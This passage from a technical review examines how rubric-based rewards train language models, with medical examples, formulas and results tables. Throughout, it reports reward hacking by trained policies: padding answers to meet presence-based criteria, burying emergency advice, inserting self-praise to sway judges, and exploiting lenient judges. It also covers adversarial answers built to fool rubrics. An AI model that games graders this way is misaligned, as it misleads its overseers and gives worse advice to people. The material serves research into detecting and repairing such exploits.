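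A derivative shows the incentive. Let pᵢ be the probability that the policy meets criterion i, wᵢ the criterion's weight and W the total weight. With positive weights, the expected reward under a sum is (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …)/W, so

∂(expected reward)/∂pᵢ = wᵢ/W

An improvement on criterion i is worth the same amount whatever else the answer contains. The researchers' alternative, ProRubric, has a model sort the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. An answer earns a group's weight, Wₖ, only if it meets every criterion in the group. If the policy meets each criterion independently, the derivative becomes

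∂(expected reward)/∂pᵢ = (Wₖ/W) × (product of pⱼ over the other criteria in the group)

Suppose the advice to seek care (5 points) and the signs of dehydration (2 points) are grouped, so that a response earns the 7 points only if it includes both. Under the sum, the derivative of the expected reward with respect to the probability of listing the signs is 2/12, or 0.17. In the group, it is 7/12 times the probability that the policy also says to seek care, which is 0.06 if that probability is 10% and 0.53 if it is 90%. Listing the signs, the easy item, therefore adds much to the expected reward only when the policy is likely to include the more important advice.

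The same formula can weaken an incentive that should stay strong. If the policy lists the signs of dehydration only 10% of the time, the derivative for the advice to seek care drops from 0.42 to 0.06. Grouping a critical criterion with one the policy seldom meets could therefore slow learning of the critical one.

ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short description ending in a failure clause, a condition that voids the whole group. For a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, it turned 32 criteria into four groups:

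| Group | Weight |
|---|---|
| Recognising an emergency | 59 |
| Explaining possible causes | 118 |
| Describing the tests to expect | 36 |
| Communicating clearly | 20 |

An answer fails the first group if it presents the situation as non-urgent. But the groups' scores are still added together, so an answer that failed to recognise the emergency could earn 174 of the 233 points, or 75%.

The researchers trained policies with several versions of the reward:

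| Reward | Physicians' criteria | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with triple weight on critical criteria | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Groups, with the original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss, which is good evidence that the formula matters. Giving the whole list a single rating worked about as well as ProRubric. Changing the weights did not help, even though a small change reversed two answers in the fever example. But a policy in training can keep adding easy material until it outweighs the critical criterion, whatever that criterion's weight.

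A test before training supports only part of this account. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed on a scale of 0 to 100. Under the sum, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9, a smaller change than a harmless paraphrase caused. With groups in the original wording, naming an item no longer raised the reward, but deleting the key advice still lowered it by only 0.8. The untrained model may have completed so few groups that deleting the advice could remove little reward.

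The same worry about adding up criterion scores led Yu and colleagues to give no reward to an answer that fails an essential criterion. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) points out that a sum also ignores the links between criteria, so an answer could earn credit for giving the right dose of the wrong medicine.

### Outside medicine

The fall seen in medicine did not occur in every domain. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also trained policies for science, dialogue and writing. Two judges, who saw no rubric, compared these policies' answers with the untrained model's. DeepSeek-V4-Pro separately scored the answers on four general criteria, such as addressing the main request first and avoiding repetition.

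| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro prefers untrained | GPT-5.6-luna prefers untrained | Change on general criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% | −28.9 |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% | −11.2 |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% | −7.1 |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% | +16.0 |

Both judges preferred the trained policies in writing and dialogue. In dialogue, GPT-5.6-luna preferred them only narrowly, and the score on the general criteria still fell.

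In science, the judges disagreed almost completely. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained policy's answers, even though it separately judged that at most 1% of those it preferred avoided redundancy, compared with 35–42% of the untrained model's answers. It seems to have given more weight to completeness than to repetition, while GPT-5.6-luna seems to have done the reverse. People could reasonably disagree in the same way, so it isn't clear that the science answers got worse overall.

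The researchers think the type of criterion explains much of the pattern. Many medical criteria only require an answer to mention something, while science criteria often require a derivation. Naming an item left the science reward unchanged in 195 of 300 tests. Science policies could still earn more by adding correct material that nobody asked for. The researchers have no firm explanation for the improvement in writing. Their science rubrics were also shorter, averaging 7.5 criteria versus 27 to 32 in the other subjects, so the effects of subject and rubric design are hard to separate.

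### Missing criteria or addition?

If missing criteria cause the damage, adding them should repair it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* contains this test, although its researchers do not present it as support for the rival explanation. They added one criterion to every rubric, requiring the response to answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. The table shows scores on the physicians' criteria:

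| Reward | Original rubric | With the added criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |
| One rating for the whole list | 36.7 | 44.1 |

Adding the criterion to a plain sum gained 8.2 points, almost as much as the 8.9 gained by grouping the original criteria. The researchers leave it out of ProRubric, with good reason, because it nearly duplicates what the physicians' criteria check. But that overlap also makes the test direct, since the original rubrics lacked something the physicians cared about. ProRubric itself doesn't separate the two explanations, because its failure clauses add prohibitions missing from the original criteria.

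Ryu and colleagues had less success when they added two general criteria, necessity and factual correctness, to the sum. The policy's win rate against the untrained model rose from 7.1% to 18.5% on HealthBench, but only from 3.1% to 4.3% on their medical test set. Giving more weight to criteria for things to avoid raised the win rate on the medical test set to 8.5%.

The weight of the added criteria may explain the difference between the studies. Medical rubrics of this kind average about 26 criteria, so two more of ordinary weight would carry about 7% of the total weight. The criterion added in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* carried between a sixth and a third of the total.

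Another experiment by Ryu and colleagues supports this reading. They had a judge decide whether each sentence was both necessary and correct, and combined the share that passed, called precision, with the rubric score. Precision was 25.5% after training on the ordinary rubric reward. It rose to 53.2% when they combined the two scores with a harmonic mean, which stays low if either score is low, and to 55.3% with a simple average. A simple average still adds the scores, so the large gain in precision came mainly from measuring what the rubric had left out and giving it half the weight. The harmonic mean kept more of the rubric's content, with 32.5% coverage compared with 26.2% for the simple average.

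Other evidence suggests that missing criteria are not the full explanation. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, trained a policy on chat rubrics that included criteria for conciseness. The policy's scores on those criteria fell steadily, but its total reward rose because gains on other criteria outweighed the losses.

Summing the criteria into one score may do little harm until a policy trains against that score. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and changed only how they were combined into a score for evaluating answers. Neither a different weighting scheme nor a hierarchy of criteria brought consistent gains. Answers in a fixed test set were not written to exploit the formula, but a policy in training will drift towards meeting easy criteria instead of hard ones wherever that raises its reward.

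For medical rubrics, missing criteria and summing the scores both matter, and their effects look similar in size. They also make each other worse, because summing is more dangerous when the rubric doesn't penalize padding, and the policy is more likely to commit an unlisted fault when doing so earns points on other criteria. Even with both fixed, the best policy scored 44.1, ten points below the untrained model.

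Judge error probably accounts for some of the remaining gap. For the untrained model's answers, 27.5% of all the physicians' criteria were marked as met by the judge from the training judge's family but as unmet by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. After training, the share was 44–46%. The policy seems to have learned to write answers that look acceptable to one family of judges, much as Mahmoud and colleagues' policies did.

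A judge's errors can also change how much each criterion counts. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* shows that a criterion's real influence is its weight multiplied by the gap between the judge's average score for answers that meet it and for answers that don't. Suppose a judge credits the advice to seek care in 95% of the answers that contain it and 45% of those that don't. The gap is 0.5, so the criterion's weight of 5 works like 2.5, hardly more than the weight of the warning about aspirin. A lenient judge can thus reduce the penalty for omitting something important, even when the rubric weights it heavily.

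Some rubrics are wrong. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests model-written rubrics on questions that the available evidence cannot answer. Under one rubric, an answer that falsely stated a definite probability of 0.0% earned 64 points more than an honest one. A perfect judge would have made this worse by applying the rubric faithfully. Grouping the criteria would not fix the problem, because they would still reward the false answer.

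### What a single score would hide

None of these comparisons is possible with a scalar reward model, which combines whatever it has learned about accuracy, tone and length into one number. Gao and colleagues could measure how far a reward model departed from their gold judge, but they couldn't change the judge while keeping the criteria fixed, or change the formula while keeping the verdicts fixed. When Ziegler and colleagues' policy began copying whole sentences, the researchers could only guess that raters had been using copied text as a sign of accuracy.

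A reward whose faults can be found is not necessarily a better reward. Xia and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on chat prompts with either a rubric sum or a modern scalar reward model, and tested the policies on Arena-Hard. Averaged over the last third of training, the rubric policy scored 67.4 and the scalar policy 77.1. They then removed the part of the scalar score that the rubric's verdicts could predict and added the remainder to the rubric reward, which raised the average to 79.6. The scalar model had evidently learned something useful for that benchmark that the rubric lacked, but the remainder is only a number, so it doesn't identify the missing criterion.

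## Does length bias carry over?

Researchers could isolate the effect of length even in a reward model's single score, because the words in an answer are easy to count. Early teams did so and found that training on human preferences tended to make answers longer. Rubric training does this too. Longer answers may meet more criteria, or the judge may be biased toward length, and only that bias would resemble the early problem.

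### Length in early human-feedback training

To limit the effect of length, Stiennon and colleagues kept only Reddit posts whose human-written summaries had between 24 and 48 tokens. Their policies still learned to write longer summaries than people had, so raters might have preferred those summaries partly for their length. When the researchers corrected for length, the preference for the larger policy's summaries over the human ones fell by about 5 percentage points, to roughly 65%.

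Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found a much larger effect in three other settings, including question answering. Most of the rise in reward during training came from longer answers, not from better answers of the same length. When the researchers replaced the reward model with a reward based only on length, the trained policies still showed most of the improvement seen with ordinary training. The main cause was the reward model, which had learned from its training comparisons to score longer answers higher.

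If raters choose the longer answer in 60% of pairs because longer answers more often contain what the user needed, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher on average. Unless the data include enough long, useless answers, it can't separate the effect of content from the effect of length. Training can then push the policy toward longer answers, because length is easier to produce than useful content.

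### What an extra sentence earns

A rubric reward can favour length even if nobody, human or machine, prefers long answers. If criterion i has weight wᵢ, the weights add up to W, and the answer does not yet meet the criterion, then adding a sentence has an expected gain of

gain = (wᵢ / W) × q

where q is the probability that the sentence gets the criterion marked as met. In the fever rubric, whose weights add up to 12, a sentence warning against aspirin might have a 90% chance of earning its 2 points, for an expected gain of 0.15. A sentence about the history of the thermometer would earn nothing, but it wouldn't cost anything either. Deleting that sentence would earn nothing, so the policy has no reason to cut it.

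The policy also has to answer without the rubric, which only the judge receives. Suppose an answer about fever could reasonably cover ten topics, and the rubric rewards five of them. A paragraph on any one topic then has a 50% chance of earning reward. If paragraphs on unrewarded topics carry no penalty, the best strategy is to cover all ten.

A criterion for conciseness can be too weak to discourage extra sentences. If it is worth 2 points, for a new total of 14, and the sentence about aspirin has a 10% chance of making the judge mark the answer as too long, the sentence still gains 0.13 on average and loses only 0.01. Once the answer has failed the conciseness criterion, further sentences lose no more points for length. Xia and colleagues' policy similarly lost points for conciseness but gained more than that elsewhere.

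Unlike the early preference for length, this incentive ends once an answer meets every criterion, because more text can't raise its score. But medical rubrics often have more than 25 criteria, so an answer can become very long before it meets them all.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured this incentive on the untrained model's answers. Adding correct, relevant material that no criterion required raised the additive reward by 22.7 points out of 100 in medicine, 18.9 in writing, 17.9 in dialogue and 10.8 in science. The same additions lowered a separate score for avoiding redundancy by 25 to 38 points.

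The formula above does not fully explain these gains. The sum can rise only when a verdict changes, so either the additions met some criteria by accident or the judge credited them towards criteria they did not meet. A lenient judge is more likely to find something it can accept in a longer response, even if it has no bias towards length itself.

### How much answers grow in training

Mahmoud and colleagues report in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778 in their medical run with gpt-oss-120b as the judge. To see which criteria were associated with this growth, they followed 500 prompts through eight checkpoints. They compared each answer with the average for its own prompt so that differences between easy and hard prompts would not distort the result.

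| Type of criterion | Correlation with length |
|---|---|
| All presence-based criteria | 0.525 |
| Safety disclaimers | 0.421 |
| Specific facts | 0.374 |
| Style | 0.113 |
| All criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content | −0.005 |

The formula predicts this pattern, since presence-based criteria carried about 90% of the weight. But the pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because length and presence-based scores both rose during training, and any two quantities that rise together will be correlated across checkpoints.

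A comparison between judges is more informative, because the rubrics and training settings stayed the same:

| Judge | Medicine: final length relative to start | Science: final length relative to start |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.1 times | 2.4 times |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.8 times | 1.6 times |

In medicine, the answers grew by 3.1 times their original length with the weaker judge and by 1.8 times with the stronger one. Using the stronger judge therefore reduced the added text by about two-fifths in medicine, and it reduced it by more than half in science. The remaining growth could come from the criteria themselves or from the stronger judge's mistakes.

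The difference in medicine might have been larger if training had not limited length to 2,000 tokens. A fourfold increase gives answers of roughly 8,600 characters, and 2,000 tokens of English is only slightly longer than that.

The growth also depended on the prompts, so the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b had not simply learned to write a fixed amount for every question. On HealthBench conversations, which were not part of its training, its responses grew from 2,067 characters to 3,444, becoming about 1.7 times as long.

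### Do graders still prefer longer answers?

Some do. *Judging the Judges* tested five language models on 50 pairs of answers in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. The expansion added no real content, so an unbiased judge should have called each pair a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the shorter one:

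| Judge | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

With only 50 pairs, these scores have a standard error of up to 0.14. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly preferred padding, but the two negative scores are compatible with no preference. In another 25 pairs, the shorter answer was incomplete because it was a truncated version of the longer one. All five judges preferred the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so GPT-4o and Claude were not just choosing whichever answer was shorter.

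These are older models, and they compared whole answers. A judge that decides whether an answer warns against aspirin has less opportunity to reward length for its own sake than one that gives a single rating for the whole list of criteria or decides whether an answer is "thorough".

Reward models have changed even more. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on school mathematics problems, where an answer can get longer without becoming less correct. For each problem, the researchers collected a wrong answer, averaging 184 words, and a correct one, averaging 171. They then had a model lengthen the correct answers to an average of 477 words. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is short or long.

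An older reward model, based on DeBERTa, showed the familiar bias toward long answers. It usually chose the correct answer when that answer was long, but did no better than chance when it was short. Several newer models had the opposite bias and were more likely to choose the short wrong answer when the correct one was wordy. Their developers had trained them on data selected to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this may have overcorrected.

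The reversal fits Singhal and colleagues' account of the early problem. If a reward model's length bias comes from the comparisons it was trained on, different comparisons can produce the opposite bias. A policy trained with one of the newer reward models might well learn to write answers that are too short, but Fein and colleagues did not train any policies to test this.

Rubric training therefore does not have to inherit a length bias from its judge. The bias varies from model to model, and a developer can test for it before choosing a judge. But a judge without this bias may not keep answers short. GPT-4o showed no preference for padding, yet the medical policy trained with its smaller relative, GPT-4o-mini, quadrupled the length of its answers. GPT-4o-mini may differ from GPT-4o in its length bias, but it also often gave credit wrongly, and the criteria rewarded answers for including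 information. Together, these could produce the growth even without a length bias.

### Correcting scores for length

Longer answers also score higher on fixed tests that use rubrics, where no policy has trained on the score. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by asking DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max for concise, ordinary or detailed answers to 406 clinical cases. Some cases had a clearly stated question, and others were built around a full laboratory report. DeepSeek's median answer grew from about 500 characters when asked to be concise to 1,900 when asked for detail, and Qwen's grew from about 820 to 2,500.

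A judge then marked each answer against criteria written by physicians, giving a score from 0 to 1. The table shows how much the score rose for every 1,000 characters:

| Model | Cases with a stated question | Laboratory reports |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.079 | 0.052 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.042 | 0.057 |

The average was 0.058, or almost 6 points out of 100. Length helped even though the benchmark gives no points to an answer with a safety-critical error, and longer answers have more room for errors.

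This doesn't prove that the benchmark is biased, because asking for detail changes what a model says as well as how much it says, and some of the extra material was presumably useful. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate combines the effects of content and length.

They used the estimate to adjust the scores of ten models. The ranking on laboratory reports stayed the same. On cases with a stated question, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro fell from 0.453 to 0.407 and lost second place to Kimi-K3, which rose from 0.442 to 0.456. If the effect measured on two models also holds for the other eight, most of the differences between models came from something other than length.

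 Their method follows one from *HealthBench Professional* (2026), in which Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues at OpenAI test models on clinicians' conversations with a chat assistant. This benchmark scores answers against physicians' criteria and then adjusts for length:

adjusted score = score − 2.94 × 10⁻⁵ × (length in characters − 2,000)

An answer of 4,400 characters loses about 7 points out of 100, while one of 1,000 characters gains about 3. The rate is half what Zhao and colleagues found, but the two rates are not directly comparable because their answers were in Chinese, which fits more meaning into each character than English does.

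Whether a policy seems to have improved can depend on the rate used to penalize length. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policy gained 9.6 points on HealthBench while its answers grew by 1,377 characters. The rate for HealthBench Professional would subtract 4.0 points for the extra length, leaving a gain of 5.6. A steeper rate of 7.84 × 10⁻⁵, used for the difficult subset HealthBench Hard, would raise the deduction to 10.8 points and turn the gain into a small loss. Both rates come from other sets of prompts, so neither adjusted result shows whether this policy improved.

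This kind of adjustment also treats all text alike, penalizing a sentence that tells a parent when to seek care as much as an equally long sentence of padding. It can make comparisons between models fairer, but it doesn't show which parts of an answer were worth including.

### Do shorter answers restore quality?

If length were the main reason that rubric-trained answers got worse, shortening them should help. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested this by halving the limit on answer length and training the medical policy again with the same additive reward. The answers became 42% shorter, but the score on the physicians' consensus criteria barely moved:

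| Policy | Physicians' criteria | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

The difference of 1.1 points is well within the variation between training runs.

The ordinary additive policy wrote about four times as much as the untrained model, so even after a 42% cut its answers were more than twice as long as the untrained model's. The test therefore cannot rule out an improvement at the untrained model's length. But ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with perhaps 7,000 for the shortened policy, and did almost 10 points better, a difference that length alone cannot explain.

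In another test, the researchers limited both the additive and ProRubric policies to 2,048 tokens. Judges who saw no rubric preferred ProRubric's answers in 83% of the medical pairs that had a winner and 79% of the science pairs. The way the reward combined the criteria still made a large difference when both policies had the same length limit.

A strong KL penalty restored the original length and most of the original quality, but it did this by keeping the policy from learning much, so the gain in coverage also disappeared.

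Length can still be harmful in itself. In one medical answer, the advice to call emergency services first appeared after 2,165 characters, where a frightened reader might never reach it. On the fever prompt, ProRubric's answer was about half as long as the additive policy's and met the physicians' criterion against burying such advice, which the additive policy's answer failed. In writing tasks, the reward also favoured added material, yet the trained policy's answers improved.

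The formula for an extra sentence may explain why a tighter limit had so little effect. When space is short, the policy gains most by keeping the sentences that earn the most reward for their length. Suppose it has a 20% chance of earning 5 points with a difficult judgement and a 90% chance of earning 2 points with a routine warning of the same length. The judgement is worth 1 point on average and the warning 1.8, so the policy keeps the warning. A tighter limit makes it write fewer sentences but doesn't change which ones the rubric rewards most. Replacing a judge that favours long answers wouldn't change that ordering either, as long as the reward still adds up the same criteria.

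## Can a rubric reward be repaired more easily than a reward model?

Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers often preferred answers containing dead web links, and a reward model trained on those choices would tend to favour such answers too. The developer can't delete that preference from the model directly. The usual repair is to collect new comparisons in which raters check the links, retrain the model, and hope that its scores don't get worse in other ways. With a rubric, the developer can add a criterion that every link must work and have a short program test the links.

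The text of a rubric is easier to repair than a reward model, which is the main practical argument for rubrics. But the reward also depends on a judge, which is as hard to edit as a reward model. A developer also has to notice a fault before fixing it, and the policy may learn to exploit another fault after the repair.

### Early remedies

Bai and colleagues could repair their reward model with weekly rounds of fresh comparisons, without having to know what had gone wrong. Raters judged answers from the newest policies, the answers an old reward model is most likely to misjudge. But the team had to pay raters for every round, and new comparisons could repeat the raters' own mistakes, such as never checking links.

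Another remedy was to train several reward models and trust a high score only when they agreed. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). One of their rules gave each answer the lowest score from any model. If three models score an answer at 2.1, 1.9 and −0.5, the policy receives −0.5, so exploiting the quirks of one or two models earns little. But in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because the models sometimes shared errors. For example, three models trained on the same raters' choices could all favour dead links.

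### Criteria drawn from comparisons

Some newer methods update the rubric during training, much as Bai and colleagues updated their reward model. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) started with rubrics written by people in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*. At each training step, OpenAI's o3-mini compared eight pairs of answers to a prompt, with one answer in each pair from the current policy and the other from an earlier version of it. o3-mini listed differences that the rubric did not cover, turned them into weighted criteria and merged duplicates, which left about eight new criteria. The judge then graded the answers on both the old and new criteria.

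The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in this way and with several alternatives. The table shows its win rates on two chat benchmarks:

| Reward | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Human rubrics | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Plus the same general criteria for every prompt | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| Plus criteria drawn from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
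| Plus criteria from comparisons with the starting policy | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
| Plus criteria from comparisons with the previous step's policy | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

Criteria drawn from comparisons did best on all three measures. The size of the gain is less certain, because the best policy's lead over human rubrics on AlpacaEval falls from 8.6 points to 2.4 after correcting for length. Some of the new criteria did target padding, such as one against "over-specification and over-enumeration".

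Rezaei and colleagues also give a formal reason to add missing criteria. They treat true quality as a weighted sum over a complete list of criteria, of which the rubric contains only some. The error in the training update then has a ceiling:

error in the update ≤ G × (total weight of the missing criteria)

where G is a typical size for the gradient of an answer's log-probability. Adding a missing criterion worth 2 points lowers the ceiling by 2G. But the result assumes that the judge grades correctly and that every added criterion belongs on the complete list.

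One of their examples shows how the second assumption can fail. A user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric rewards mentioning that limewater turns milky. One answer adds that this reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which is false because sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky. The researchers suggest that this is a useful statement the rubric misses. A criterion based on it would reward a false claim, though a chemist could read the criterion and delete it.

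*Chasing the Tail* (2025) focuses on comparing very good answers. As training proceeds, the policy writes more answers that score near the top, so misranking the best answers does more damage than misranking poor ones. The method has a model compare strong, varied answers, some from more capable models, and refine the rubric until it distinguishes between them. In *Rubric Armor* (2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested their own version of this method on nine sets of answer pairs with known preferences. The resulting rubrics favoured the better answer 74.0% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly from the prompt.

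*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used evolving rubrics to train an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and writes research reports. Before training, a model ran searches on each question and wrote initial criteria from the results. During training, GPT-4.1 read all the current answers to a question, along with their search results, and wrote two kinds of criteria. Positive criteria rewarded strengths or facts that the rubric had missed, and negative ones penalised faults such as copying retrieved text word for word to make citations look accurate. Ziegler and colleagues' policy had also copied its sources, but their reward model had no rubric to which they could add a criterion against copying.

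To keep the rubric short, the system discards new criteria that give every answer to a prompt the same score, and keeps those whose scores vary most. The policy's average over four research benchmarks rose from 53.9 before reinforcement learning to 65.6 afterwards, slightly above the 64.9 of OpenAI's Deep Research. The gain comes from the whole training stage, which also rewarded correct formatting, searching and citation, so it does not measure how much evolving rubrics improve on fixed ones.

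Keeping the criteria that vary most may also have a drawback. In *Rubric Dropout*, where gold scores fell late in training, Yang and colleagues tried POW3R, a related method that gives more weight to criteria on which the answers differ. Its late gold score in medicine was 27.0, compared with 28.2 for ordinary training. They suggest that the extra weight may fall on the criteria that the policy is learning to exploit. The difference is small and comes from one run of a simplified version of POW3R, but it is a reason to test Shao and colleagues' selection rule separately.

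All three methods bring comparisons between answers back into a reward that was supposed to grade each answer on its own, although Shao and colleagues' system compares a whole group at once instead of pairs. A language model now makes the comparison, which takes little enough compute to do at every step, and the result is a written criterion instead of a difference between two scores. The criterion can be inspected, but the model's choice of which differences matter is again a kind of holistic judgement, so a model biased toward polished prose may write criteria that reward it.

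### Rewriting a faulty criterion

Fan and Yoon (2026) tested the most direct form of repair in *MetaRubric*. In one of their examples, a patient asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent, and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The policy only said that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gave it credit. A judge is more likely to make that mistake when the criterion says "considers the patient's location" than when it says "asks for the patient's location".

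Clearer wording in a rubric cannot fix a judge that doesn't check for the evidence. Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit and removed everything that met the criterion. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. The researchers therefore changed the grading as well as the rubric. Their judge separately scores whether the answer meets the criterion, contains the required content and supports it with evidence, then uses the lowest of the three scores.

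Between stages of training, a model proposes clearer wording for the criteria based on the policy's recent answers. The system accepts a revision only if it makes the judge agree more with a panel of reference judges on held-out answers and a separate review finds that the requirement has not changed. Without these checks, criteria rewritten to fit the policy's answers might drift towards whatever the policy already does. By the end, the system had revised 45.2% of the criteria for HealthBench conversations.

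If a rubric could be repaired once and for all, a new policy trained on the final version should do about as well. It did not:

| Training of the 4-billion-parameter model | HealthBench-Hard, accuracy | Dental X-ray questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.83 | 20.59 |
| Original rubrics, ordinary GRPO | 10.56 | 23.18 |
| Final rubrics, with no further changes | 9.04 | 21.78 |
| Rubrics revised during training | 13.02 | 26.35 |

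The final rubrics recovered only 5.0% and 20.7% of the full method's gains, and did worse than the original rubrics. Fan and Yoon think the revisions helped because they matched the errors the policy was making at the time, so criteria suited to a late stage may be less useful at the start. Each result comes from a single run. If the results hold up, a repaired rubric is less reusable than a developer might expect from reading it, and the developer would have to keep repairing it, as Bai and colleagues kept retraining their reward model.

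The full method's advantage also depends on which method it is compared with. On PubMedQA, a test of medical questions with known answers, the 8-billion-parameter model reached 76.8% accuracy with the full method and 70.0% with ordinary GRPO. With DAPO, a modified version of GRPO, it reached 76.6% without any change to the rubrics.

### Repairs before training

A developer can also add criteria against tricks that earlier policies have used. For example, some policies learned to praise themselves with sentences such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which led judges to accept that the advice was relevant. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) added a fixed set of criteria penalising known faults to its rubrics. Adding such a list takes little effort once somebody has written it, but the list can't cover a trick that nobody has seen. General criteria had mixed results in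 Rezaei and colleagues' experiment, lowering the win rate on AlpacaEval by 2 points and raising it on Arena-Hard by 1.4. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* recommends targeted negative criteria as a next step but does not test them in training.

The method in *Rubric Armor* searches for new ways to exploit a rubric before training starts. One model writes an answer intended to earn full marks despite a serious defect. If the usual judge gives it full marks and a second judge confirms the defect, a repair model revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact. The process repeats for up to seven rounds. In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checked only the name of the capital, so the repair adds a check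 of its location.

The repaired rubrics favoured the better answer in 77.1% of the test pairs, 7 percentage points more than the rubrics a model wrote directly. Most of that gain required the attacking model to write bad answers designed to deceive. Accuracy was 71.7% when it only described possible defects and 72.8% when it wrote ordinary answers that met the rubric. The number of criteria hardly grew, so longer rubrics do not explain the improvement.

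The researchers then trained three policies on rubrics for 2,000 prompts. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons with other ways of writing rubrics, but the size of its advantage varied. The 3-billion-parameter policy had a length-corrected AlpacaEval score of 24.3 with RubricArmor and 18.2 with directly written rubrics. For a stronger 4-billion-parameter policy, the scores were 42.4 and 41.7.

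These scores were taken after training, so they don't show whether quality peaked and then fell. The attacks also miss an important weakness of additive rewards, because a successful attack has to meet every criterion. In the fever example, the answer that omitted the advice to seek care won with only 7 of 12 points. RubricArmor would not count that answer as an attack, even though a policy could learn from it. Fixing that weakness requires a different formula, such as the grouped criteria in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which recovered only part of the lost quality.

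### Leaving criteria out at random

Yang and colleagues keep the wording of the criteria but, at each step, drop a new random 30% or 50% of a prompt's criteria from the reward, always leaving at least three. The same remaining criteria apply to every answer to the prompt, so the scores stay comparable. A template that satisfies "well-organized" then earns credit only when that criterion is in use. The method needs no extra calls to the judge and no list of known faults.

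The fever rubric shows how dropping criteria can change an update. On the full rubric, answer B beats answer A by 7 points to 6, even though B omits the advice to seek care. If training drops two of the five criteria, ten selections are possible. A wins in the six that include the advice to seek care, and B wins in the other four. If these are the only two answers in the group, the size of the win doesn't affect the update, so over many steps the policy would move towards A.

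Yang and colleagues' analysis covers the advantage before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If each criterion is dropped independently with probability f, the average advantage shrinks by a factor of 1 − f but keeps its direction. The main effect is extra noise, with variance

f(1 − f) × (w₁²δ₁² + w₂²δ₂² + …)

where wⱼ is a criterion's weight and δⱼ is the difference between the answer's verdict on it and the group's average. The noise is greatest when one heavy criterion decides the result, which should slow the policy from learning a trick that satisfies only that criterion. It could equally slow the learning of a single criterion that matters, such as the advice to seek care. The researchers suggest exempting critical criteria from dropout but have not tried it.

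The table shows average gold scores late in training, from steps 400 to 600:

| Policy and subject | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

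Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the 8-billion-parameter policy's gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points when half the criteria were dropped. Peak scores were about the same, so dropout would help little if a developer could stop training at the peak. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too few of the qualities that matter.

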